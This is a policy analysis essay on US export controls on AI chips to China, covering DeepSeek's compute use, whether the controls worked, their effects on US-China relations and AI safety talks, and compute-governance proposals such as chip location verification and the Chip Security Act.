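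DeepSeek said it had trained its models only on H800s, the export-compliant version of the H100, as the A800 was of the A100. Nvidia could legally sell both chips to China until the October 2023 revision of the controls. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Congress that Chinese companies bought an enormous number of them that year, when Nvidia's total sales to China exceeded $9 billion. He also pointed out that DeepSeek would have had a reason to hide any H100s, since disclosing them would mean admitting to a breach of American law. He knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023.

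DeepSeek used few chips for what it achieved, whatever their exact mix. Epoch AI estimates that training its R1 model, released in January 2025, took 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations. xAI's Grok 3, released a month later, took about 3.5 × 10²⁶, nearly 90 times as many, and scored slightly lower on Epoch AI's index. The comparison favors DeepSeek because it counts only training, and R1 does more of its computing afterward, when it reasons at length before answering.

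OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, is a fairer comparison. It took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train and scored almost the same as R1. An American developer therefore used compute as efficiently as DeepSeek seven months later, without a chip shortage forcing it to. DeepSeek achieved this efficiency early, but other developers were making similar gains, much as Amodei had argued at the time.

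Efficiency did not remove the need for compute. In July 2024, Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company's problem had never been money but was the ban on advanced chips. A year earlier, he had said that High-Flyer "always aimed to deploy as much computational power as possible".

Huawei's chips did not fill the gap at first. DeepSeek tried to train a successor to R1 on them, but could not complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia's chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also attributes a delay in DeepSeek's next model to Huawei's chips, and says that DeepSeek's models still generated most of their answers on Western hardware.

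That may be changing. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, an August 2026 analysis of a leaked transcript of Liang's remarks, leaves open whether that claim is plausible. If it is true, Chinese hardware can now handle at least one kind of large training run that DeepSeek and Huawei together failed to complete.

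### Why nobody can isolate the effect

Epoch AI's measurements of the lag between US and Chinese models begin in 2023, after the October 2022 rule, so they don't establish how far behind Chinese developers were before the controls. There is also no way to observe how large the lag would have been if China had kept buying chips freely.

Stockpiles delayed whatever effect the controls have. In 2025, DeepSeek was still producing new models with H800s it had bought in 2022 and 2023. Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on H20s between that chip's launch in 2024 and its ban in April 2025. In 2026, Huawei was still using HBM that Chinese firms had bought before December 2024. A measurement taken in 2025 therefore reflects what Chinese companies could buy two years earlier more than it reflects the rules in force in 2025.

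Chinese developers can also learn from American work by using published methods and by training their own models on the answers of American ones. This shortens the lag with less compute than the original research required. Chip controls might work exactly as intended and still leave only a small gap between American and Chinese models, because the American models, or at least their answers, are available over the internet.

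China would have less compute than the US even without the controls, partly because its AI companies have less revenue to spend on chips. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. The effect of lower revenue is hard to separate from the effect of the controls, because a company that cannot get chips also has less to sell.

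Beijing's decisions have also widened the gap. An H200 is as fast at arithmetic as an H100, so the 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong would have increased China's compute by nearly a third from its end-2025 level. Washington had agreed to allow exports of such chips. Their absence from Chinese data centres in November 2026 was mainly China's choice, but anyone simply comparing national totals would attribute it to American export controls.

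The sizes of training runs are the best available sign that the shortage is real. Epoch AI's estimates for four leading Chinese models of 2025, from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, range from 3.6 to 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Its more speculative estimates for American models of the same year are 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, about 14 to 140 times as large as those four. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is a partial exception among Chinese models, at perhaps 1.5 × 10²⁵. The similar size of the four companies' runs suggests a common limit, although it could be money as well as chips.

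### Did the controls fail, or were they too loose?

People who think the controls failed can point out that Chinese developers' models are months behind US models four years after the rule, whereas its planners had hoped for the largest possible lead. SMIC now makes 7 nm-class chips in volume, and Huawei's output of AI chips nearly doubled in a year. Treasury officials had predicted in the internal debate that China would catch up whatever the United States did.

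That prediction has not come true for chips. Huawei produces a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, and Epoch AI expects the gap between their best chips to grow from about sevenfold in 2026 to more than seventeenfold in 2027. Even on very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei would produce only 12% to 18% as much compute in 2030 as Nvidia does in 2028. A critic can still reply that the gap hardly matters if Chinese developers can stay seven months behind with so little compute.

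The other reading is that the controls were never tight enough to test. For a year, Chinese companies could legally buy chips that were nearly as good as the banned ones. In 2024, Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China while Huawei made 200,000, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Smuggled chips added perhaps another 50% to what China had obtained legally, and until November 2026 a Chinese firm could rent the best American hardware in Malaysia. McGuire warns that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029. This is plausible given Epoch AI's figures, by which Huawei would produce about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 if it had only Chinese HBM.

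This reading explains the facts at least as well as the first, but its defenders can use it to excuse almost any result. Every control has gaps, so they can always blame the latest Chinese success on one that officials have not yet closed. The next two years should provide a better test, because the stockpiled memory is running out and the rental rule has taken effect. If Chinese developers are short of compute in 2028 and their models are still only seven months behind, loose controls will no longer be a convincing explanation for the small lead.

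## Did the controls make the race between the United States and China worse?

The controls pushed Chinese companies towards Chinese chips and led China to restrict some of its mineral exports. There is much less evidence that the controls made war more likely, and they have not stopped the two governments from talking about AI safety. American companies had been citing the race with China to ask for money and lighter rules since about 2017, five years before the October 2022 rule.

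A lead of seven or eight months helps safety less if the controls that produced it also made Chinese developers hurry or made an agreement with Beijing harder to reach. Critics can list many things that went wrong after the rule, but some of them had begun earlier, so the argument depends largely on when each one started.

### Using the threat or keeping it

In January 2023, three months after the rule, CNAS's *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China*, a commentary in *Foreign Policy*, argued that the rule was a mistake because it gave up long-term U.S. leverage over Chinese AI and sped up China's effort to make its own chips. The commentary recommended keeping China dependent on American technology so that Washington could cut off the supply when it had to.

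Khan had wanted much the same in 2021. The commentary added that the power to deny chips was becoming exponentially more valuable. If AI needs more compute every year, losing the supply hurts more every year, so a country that can threaten to cut it off does better to wait. NSC officials reasoned from the same exponential growth but concluded that it was best to act early.

The choice depends partly on how fast a cut-off would work. Chips keep running for years after delivery, as DeepSeek's use of its old H800s showed. If Washington had kept allowing sales until a crisis, China would have entered it with several years' supply of the best chips, and any rumour of a ban would have made its companies buy more. The leverage CNAS wanted to keep was real but would have taken effect slowly.

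The NSC also doubted that China would have stayed dependent. According to Chivvis and Hsia's Carnegie Endowment study, Biden's team argued that President Xi's drive for domestic chipmaking had already undermined the case for selling. McGuire later wrote in an opinion article that engagement had built up Chinese firms that then forced out their foreign competitors.

### China's chip policy before and after the rule

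China was spending heavily on chips before October 2022. Its national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47 billion) in 2024. The second round was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second. The growth began before the rule and may have sped up after it, but three rounds are too few to show a trend.

The 1 trillion yuan package Reuters reported in December 2022 looks more like a reaction to the controls. Spread over five years, it came to nearly $29 billion a year, about twice the subsidies Khan had estimated in 2021. But officials rarely prepare a plan of that size in two months, and the figure is for planned spending, which may differ from what was actually spent.

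Beijing's rules on buying chips changed more clearly. In 2019 the government ordered its own offices to replace foreign computers and software within three years, but it let commercial AI companies choose their own chips. They mostly bought Nvidia's until Beijing stopped purchases of the H20 in autumn 2025 and then held back large imports of the H200.

China therefore put its strictest limits on American AI chips just when the United States was offering to sell more of them. This supports CNAS's warning in one respect, since an offer of chips gives Washington no leverage over a government that refuses them. It also supports Chhabra's view that China buys a technology only until it can make its own. The sequence of events also fits a third explanation, that Washington's reversals gave Chinese customers a reason to look for other suppliers, even though it ended up willing to sell. Washington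 had banned the H20 and allowed it again only months before Beijing told companies not to buy it.

The effect of the controls is easier to see for private companies. At first, those that could not buy an H100 usually bought a weakened Nvidia chip instead, so less money reached Chinese chipmakers than Matheny and Khan had feared. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers combined these export-compliant chips with better software and with models that needed less compute. As the weakened chips became harder to get, more orders went to Huawei.

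Huawei is the best example of export controls producing self-reliance. The political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno point out in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that newspapers called the company "crippled" after the first Trump administration cut off its supplies. It recovered by developing its own technology and selling a wider range of products, and it had to write its own operating system. The restrictions clearly caused some of this, but they were imposed on one company in 2019 and 2020, before the October 2022 controls.

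Paul Triolo adds in The Cairo Review that Eric Schmidt now more or less admits that the controls sped up China's progress. Schmidt had chaired a commission that recommended controls on chipmaking equipment, so this is a notable change of mind. It is still one man's opinion, not a measurement of the controls' effect.

The controls caused Chinese companies to change what they bought. The evidence doesn't show whether they also sped up the government's drive towards self-reliance. That drive began before the rule and accelerated after it, but the cause could have been the rule, the earlier campaign against Huawei, or Chinese chips becoming good enough to use.

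### Minerals in return

China also retaliated by withholding raw materials, as Khan had warned it might. In August 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, another metal used in chips. On 3 December 2024 it banned the sale of both metals and antimony to the United States. BIS had restricted high-bandwidth memory the day before, so the ban was almost certainly a response. Chivvis and Hsia describe the restrictions of late 2024 as retaliation, and think Beijing probably also meant them as a warning to the incoming Trump administration.

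Chinese leaders concluded that they needed "technological deterrence", meaning the ability to answer American restrictions with threats of their own. The chip controls thus helped start a second contest, over which country could do more damage by refusing to sell to the other.

The rare-earth restrictions of 2025 are harder to attribute to the chip controls. Triolo counts them as a response to American controls, and expected them to stop production at electric-car makers and other companies. But they came during a trade war over tariffs, which was at least as likely a cause as the chip controls. China suspended some of the restrictions in October 2025, and Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026, the same day as the tariff truce.

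The mineral restrictions gave China something to bargain with. In spring 2025 Washington restricted the H20 and American chip-design software. Lind and Mastanduno recount that by August it had allowed both again, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese minerals. That exchange complicates the CNAS argument, because the United States gained leverage by imposing a ban and then offering to lift it, but had to give up the ban to use that leverage. Lind and Mastanduno object that a government cannot keep a technology from a rival's military while also trading it for other things.

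### What happened with CoCom

The United States had tried to keep technology from a rival superpower before. From 1949 to 1994, it ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, with Japan and most of its NATO allies. The members met in Paris to agree on lists of goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. Lind and Mastanduno conclude from CoCom that control lists grow, restricted goods get through anyway, and allies quarrel.

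American officials at first wanted CoCom to cover only goods of direct military use. In the 1970s they began to worry more about the knowledge needed to make such goods, which is harder to separate from ordinary commerce. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, they pressed their allies to restrict personal computers, including ones in common commercial use. Officials found it safer to control too much than too little, because members of Congress publicised any sale that seemed to have helped the Soviet army.

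From 2022 to 2024, each time Chinese companies found a way around the chip controls, BIS extended them to more chips, machines and buyers. If this continues, it could make the race worse, because each extension gives Beijing a new reason for distrust and Chinese companies a new reason to find substitutes. Lind and Mastanduno expected the controls to keep expanding under the second Trump administration, but the administration loosened them in December 2025 by opening the way for H200 sales, then tightened them eleven months later by restricting rented computing power.

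The goods got through to the Soviet Union in large quantities. By the early 1980s, about 1,000 KGB agents were working to obtain foreign technology. The US Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

According to Lind and Mastanduno, the Soviet Union was held back because its economy could not make good use of the foreign technology it obtained. Managers of one chemical plant, for example, had British suppliers rewrite their instructions to say how many times to turn a valve and in which direction. Importing equipment kept Soviet industry dependent on the West, and CNAS hoped chip sales would do the same to China. Lind and Mastanduno think China is different because its companies absorb foreign technology and improve on it. If they are right, selling China more chips would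 have been less likely to keep it dependent.

The worst quarrel among the allies began in 1987, when American analysts found that Soviet submarines had become much quieter. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets the machines that shaped their new propellers. Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests but agreed after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment. The chip controls also depend on trust among the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, and Triolo writes that the last two joined unwillingly.

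CoCom shows that a long-lasting technological lead may bring little security. The Soviet Union was behind in most advanced technology from the 1970s on but remained a serious military threat until it collapsed. This history cannot show what the controls on China have caused.

### Taiwan and the risk of war

Stephen Clare pointed out in 2022 that less trade might make war more likely, but that delaying the moment when one power overtakes another might make it less likely.

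The benefit of a delay depends on what follows it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly risk of war is 0.2% in ordinary times and 0.6% in the five years when China is overtaking the United States. Suppose also that the controls postpone those five years to the next decade, but raise the ordinary risk to 0.3% until then.

| | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| First ten years | 5 × 0.2% + 5 × 0.6% = 4% | 10 × 0.3% = 3% |
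| Next five years | 5 × 0.2% = 1% | 5 × 0.6% = 3% |
| Total | 5% | 6% |

In this example, the controls lower the risk in the first decade but raise it over the whole period. The delay reduces the total risk only if something changes in the meantime, such as a settlement over Taiwan, or if China never catches up.

Triolo warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan, when it otherwise would not, if it believed that American companies were close to building AGI with chips made there and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Either government might also attack the other's data centres with computer viruses or missiles. The belief would be enough to cause an attack, even if AGI were still far away.

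American companies would depend on TSMC with or without export controls, so the controls did not create this danger. They could add to it by leaving China with less hope of keeping up peacefully and less to lose if an attack destroyed TSMC's factories. The second effect is probably small, because most Chinese companies can still have slower chips made in Taiwan, and China would lose far more in a war than its supply of AI chips. Triolo himself thinks Chinese officials know about the idea that AGI could give a decisive advantage but have probably not thought through its implications.

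Chivvis and Hsia interviewed 33 former Biden officials about relations with China in these years, and Taiwan comes up in their study as a much more serious problem than chips. American allies began to warn of a collision after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, two months before the rule. Biden and Xi met in Bali five weeks after the rule and agreed to set up a private channel between Jake Sullivan and the senior Chinese diplomat Wang Yi. The channel did not open until May 2023, a delay Chivvis and Hsia attribute to a Chinese spy balloon that crossed the United States in February, American arms sales to Taiwan, and the export controls. When Sullivan and Wang met in Vienna, Wang called American policy on Taiwan the biggest risk in the relationship.

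The controls increased Chinese suspicion. Beijing had come to believe that the United States was using them, along with sanctions, to undermine China's economy while surrounding it militarily. Yet its reaction to the further restrictions of 2023 and 2024 was fairly restrained. The former officials credit their own diplomacy, but China's slowing economy may have mattered as much.

According to these accounts, the controls contributed to mistrust and to a delay of up to six months in opening the channel. The evidence doesn't show whether the controls changed the risk of war, or when any change happened. Four years without a war are weak evidence that the controls didn't raise the risk, because at risks as low as those in the example, four peaceful years would be likely even if the controls had doubled it.

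### Talks on AI safety

Triolo's broadest charge is that American policy has "blocked" progress on an international system for AI safety. He argues that no set of rules can work worldwide unless the Chinese government and Chinese companies help write it. He also quotes Dario Amodei's 2017 warning that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

The two governments have nevertheless held talks, sometimes within weeks of a change in the controls.

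| Date | What the two governments did | Chip controls at the time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Attended the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain; agreed to begin talks on AI risks | Tightened a month earlier |
| May 2024 | Held those talks in Geneva | In force |
| November 2024 | Agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons | Tightened two weeks later |
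| September 2026 | Discussed AI during trade talks; agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | H200 sales allowed under licence |
| November 2026 | Planned another round | Extended to rented computing power |

The meetings have achieved little so far. The Geneva talks produced no joint statement, and the promise about nuclear weapons restricts something that neither government was openly planning. Almost two years then passed before the next official dialogue. The United States has also held back at times. It refused to sign the final declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025, which China signed and where Triolo saw China present a new network of AI safety organisations.

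The September 2026 talks come closest to a test of Triolo's claim. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Greer said that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not up for discussion, although Stanciuc writes that Beijing had asked for the chips and equipment more consistently than for anything else. China discussed AI anyway, when it could have refused until the Americans agreed to discuss chips. Its commerce ministry described the meeting as the countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

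Days later, Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted to discuss testing advanced systems before release and keeping humans in charge of important decisions. China's public summary mentioned neither. As of 17 November, the governments had not said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report, or on what date in November they would meet.

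Several obstacles to cooperation have nothing to do with chips. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The Chinese military also declined American calls during the 2023 balloon incident. Chivvis and Hsia report that Chinese officials opposed better crisis communication on principle because they thought it would encourage the United States to take more risks. In July 2024, China broke off talks on nuclear weapons in protest at arms sales to Taiwan.

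On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the output of American ones. China rejected the charge. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the talks did not include the companies themselves, which would keep competing whatever the governments agreed.

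Triolo reports that several leading Chinese AI organisations are on US blacklists, which makes it harder for them to take part in international conferences. The chip rule did not put them on those lists, though the Commerce Department, which issued the rule, also keeps one such blacklist, the Entity List.

Triolo recommended that Washington relax its controls on chips for running AI models to build trust. Washington has since done so, first with the H20 and then with the H200. The new dialogue began nine months after Trump's decision on the H200, which is consistent with Triolo's idea, but Beijing showed little interest in the chips, so the relaxed controls are probably not why it cooperated. During the Cold War, too, some State Department officials wanted to ease export controls to win Soviet agreement on arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union also reached agreements while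 CoCom was in place, including a treaty to eliminate their medium-range nuclear missiles, which they signed in 1987, the year the Toshiba sale came to light.

The record contradicts the claim that the controls block talks. It cannot show how much more the talks might have achieved without them.

### Beijing's answer to Amodei

A limit on the speed of AI development would require much more of China than a hotline would. Amodei's September 2026 essay proposed a plan that included both such a limit and tighter chip controls. China's commerce ministry took the essay as evidence of what the American government wanted, although Amodei is the chief executive of a private company.

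The state-run Global Times then asked three Chinese researchers for their views. Stan summarises them under a headline about Beijing calling the plan a Cold War script. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, found the plan hostile. He said Amodei admitted that slowing AI would eventually require China's cooperation, yet wanted to restrict China's chips, computing power and models so that the American lead would grow. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models and so has a commercial interest in restricting them. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

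Xiang's objection is the clearest evidence that the controls make a deeper agreement harder. China is behind in compute, so a slowdown that leaves the chip controls in place could keep it in second place. Even a Chinese official who cares about safety could reject that offer. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, made the related point to Lim and Kok that China sees the American wish to widen the gap as the main problem in the two countries' competition over AI.

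But these are public statements from people with an interest in making them. A government that wants to catch up would probably dislike a slowdown with or without chip controls, and can use the controls as a respectable excuse. Nobody has offered Beijing a mutual slowdown that included relief from the controls, so we don't know how it would respond. The New York talks also still went ahead six days after the ministry's attack.

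The controls are therefore a stated cause of Beijing's hostility to Amodei's plan, but it is harder to say whether they are the real cause. Amodei's defenders can also answer that the United States would be foolish to give up the controls before China had agreed to anything.

### The race as a sales argument

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher at Cambridge, thinks the race is largely an American invention. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he calls the idea that the two countries are competing for global dominance a fiction in important respects, because a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. He writes that the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

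In a forthcoming paper, Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors trace how companies have used the story of a race with China, and one of the co-authors summarised the paper in Transformer in 2026. American fears took hold in 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that strict rules on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

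Military suppliers made similar arguments. The heads of Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and both companies won large contracts. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The rise is consistent with lobbying having worked but does not show that lobbying caused it, because the war in Ukraine and progress in AI gave the Pentagon other reasons to ask for more.

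Companies cited competition with China as an argument against safety rules most openly after 2022. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". In its advice on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds the same pattern in other companies' submissions and in Congress. It argues that companies that present themselves as vital to national security encourage the government to speed up AI instead of regulating it.

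This research shows that companies made the argument, but whether it worked is harder to establish. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but opponents had given him many other reasons to. A year later he signed SB 53, a weaker safety law, while the companies were still talking about China.

Talk of a race between the United States and China was already five years old when the October 2022 rule came out, so it is also hard to blame the rule for starting it. The rule is more plausibly a result of that talk, since Biden's officials adopted it to keep ahead of China. Some companies use the race to argue against the controls. Nvidia says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, and David Sacks has defined victory as a world that runs on American chips and software. Talk of a race would probably continue if the controls ended. The evidence doesn't show that the rule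 caused this talk or changed its timing, though the rule may have made the idea of a race more believable by giving it the government's support.

The story of a race could still do harm if China came to believe it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even if China is not racing now, it may feel forced to start. Shortly before a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, the Trump administration published a plan that opened with the claim that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, heard a Chinese participant at the meeting say that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. The participant described the effect that critics fear, but this is one person's remark, and it concerns American rhetoric, not chips.

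China's official plans and the funding of its AI companies suggest that it is not racing to AGI. Its main AI strategy, AI+, is about using the technology throughout the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Zhipu, a Chinese company that does aim for AGI, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

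Published plans are weak evidence of what a government intends, and some Chinese behaviour looks more competitive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the Bank of China's announcement of a 1 trillion yuan investment and a Reuters report that the government had told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States. Triolo has suggested that a decision in Beijing to direct the country's scarce chips to one or two companies would be a more telling sign. In the spring of 2026, Transformer found no concerted government effort to pool compute this way.

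## How did the rule change compute governance itself?

The October 2022 rule turned compute governance from a set of proposals into government policy, and much of the later research tried to fix the rule's weaknesses. Nvidia sold chips designed to fit under the limits, smugglers took others to China, and officials had no reliable way to find a chip after it left the factory. When BIS revised the rule in October 2023, it asked the public for technical ways to stop buyers from linking large numbers of chips to train dangerous models. Researchers had suggested some of these ideas earlier (*Malicious Use* asked in 2018 whether chips could help with audits), and ChatGPT, released almost eight weeks after the rule, would have drawn people to the subject anyway, but the rule gave the government a practical need for the research.

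### Checking a training run

In March 2023, Yonadav Shavit, a doctoral student at Harvard, published *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. The paper proposes a three-part scheme meant to let governments enforce rules on large training runs at home and check that other countries are keeping to an agreement.

1. The chip's built-in software, or firmware, occasionally records a fingerprint of the model in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.
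2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model. When inspectors find a fingerprint on a chip, the developer has to show which run it came from. The inspectors repeat parts of that run to check that the record is true.
3. Governments track chips from the fab onwards, so that nobody can build up a large secret stock.

Inspectors would need to examine only a small share of the chips. Suppose a country declares a million chips and uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden training run, and each of those chips keeps at least one fingerprint of the run. If inspectors pick 300 of the million chips at random, the chance that they miss every chip used in the run is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. They could repeat the training in a data centre that both sides trust, so the developer would not have to give its secrets to a rival.

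Inspectors cannot sample a chip that the country never declared, so the third part of the scheme supports the other two. It relies on the same concentrated supply chain as export controls. Shavit also left hard technical problems open. Nobody had an efficient way to prove that a training record was genuine, and the firmware would have to resist tampering by an owner who physically held the chip and perhaps had a government's help.

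### Governance functions built into chips

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 CNAS report by Aarne, Fist and Withers, started from export controls. It proposed building security features into AI chips so that governments could set narrower rules than a ban on a whole country. For example, a chip might need an operating licence that expires unless the regulator renews it. A smuggled chip would not get a renewal and so would stop working. Other features could confirm a chip's location or limit how many chips an owner can connect.

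Much of the technology already existed. Phones run only software that their maker has signed, and Nvidia's data-centre chips have related features for protecting customers' data. Whether such features are secure enough depends on who will try to break them. Aarne, Fist and Withers divided chip owners into those with little reason to tamper, those who would tamper only if they could hide it, and those who would tamper openly. Existing features might be good enough for the first group. A government that has smuggled in thousands of chips belongs to the last group, and can take a few of them apart to look for weaknesses.

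They wanted the US government to let chipmakers export chips with the features more freely, as a reward for adding them. This would bring back part of Khan's 2021 plan, which would have let ordinary Chinese companies buy chips as long as governments knew who had them.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

A month later, Sastry, Heim and colleagues sorted these and other ideas by what they let a government do. It can gain visibility by requiring companies to report large training runs, or by keeping an international register of AI chips. It can change the allocation of compute, for instance by giving more to safety researchers or poorer countries, or by pooling it in a joint international project. It can also enforce rules through the hardware, with limits on networking or with chips that start a risky training run only if several parties approve, much as some nuclear weapons need more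 than one person's authorisation.

The October 2022 rule was mostly about allocation under this division. It controlled which country got the chips but gave the US government little information about how anyone used them.

The 19 co-authors also warned that governments could misuse all three powers. Monitoring could expose private data and trade secrets, and a regulator able to switch off chips could use that ability against political opponents or to protect established companies. They recommended leaving small-scale computing alone, using methods that reveal as little as possible, reviewing the limits regularly, and giving affected people procedural safeguards. They also recommended using compute controls only for dangers that justify acting before harm occurs. The 2022 rule met few of these conditions, although it left most consumer chips alone.

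### Finding a chip by timing a signal

Of all these ideas, location checks came closest to becoming law, mainly because smuggling was the problem officials most wanted to solve.

The usual method sends a message from a trusted server to the chip and times the reply. The chip signs its answer with a secret digital key, which shows that the reply came from that chip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

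maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip delay in milliseconds

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 45 milliseconds. The chip's owner can make it seem farther away by delaying the response, but can't make it seem closer, because the signal can't be sped up. To fake a closer location, the owner would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a machine near the server.

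Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports a CSET estimate that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, or a timing error of about a third of a millisecond. This is precise enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. The method also cannot show who is using a chip. Chips in Malaysia would pass every location check even if a Chinese company were renting them, which is why BIS needed a separate rule on rentals in November 2026.

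On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool estimates a GPU's location from server data and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about 1% of the 10.4 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have made in 2025 and 2026. Nvidia did not give a starting date. The tool relies on signed reports that are available only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, which excludes the H100s and A100s that smugglers already have.

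Some buyers will accept tracking if it gets them chips. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Illinois company with a base in Malaysia, worried that the rental rule was "vilifying an entire region". But he said that if promising to use the tool helped his customers get approval, "by all means, we're going to do it."

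### The Chip Security Act

The *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House, 2025) would make such checks a condition of export. Republicans and Democrats introduced the bill in both houses of Congress in May 2025, and later drafts are milder.

| | May 2025 | March 2026, House committee | June 2026, offered for the defence bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring checks | 180 days | One year | One year |
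| Method | Location verification | Inspections, signal timing or other methods | Inspections, signed assurances, signal timing or other methods |
| Telling BIS when a check fails | Required | Required | At the Commerce Department's discretion |
| Review of stronger methods | After one year | After two years | After two years |

The last column comes from the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The amendment would require the Commerce Department to study the possible methods first, report to Congress within 210 days and propose regulations within 270. The requirement in the column would apply to data-centre chips sent abroad. To define those chips in law, the amendment relies mainly on control-list entry 3A090, which BIS created in the October 2022 rule.

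The amendment lets the department keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, but does not require it to. It does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a device that disables a chip outside an approved area, or any physical change to the hardware. The department could also waive the requirements if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticised the March version of the Act from the point of view of someone who expects dangerous AI soon. Rehman, who supports a pause in AI development and has no legal training, pointed out that stronger methods might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passes. The Act also calls for "periodic" inspections, which an owner could prepare for by moving chips in or out beforehand. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits to prevent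 this kind of preparation.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, later said that Nvidia's staff had told him in private that "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster had nothing in writing. But three weeks after Foster's interview, Nvidia decided to impose its own tool on customers, which makes the industry's objection hard to defend, at least for new chips.

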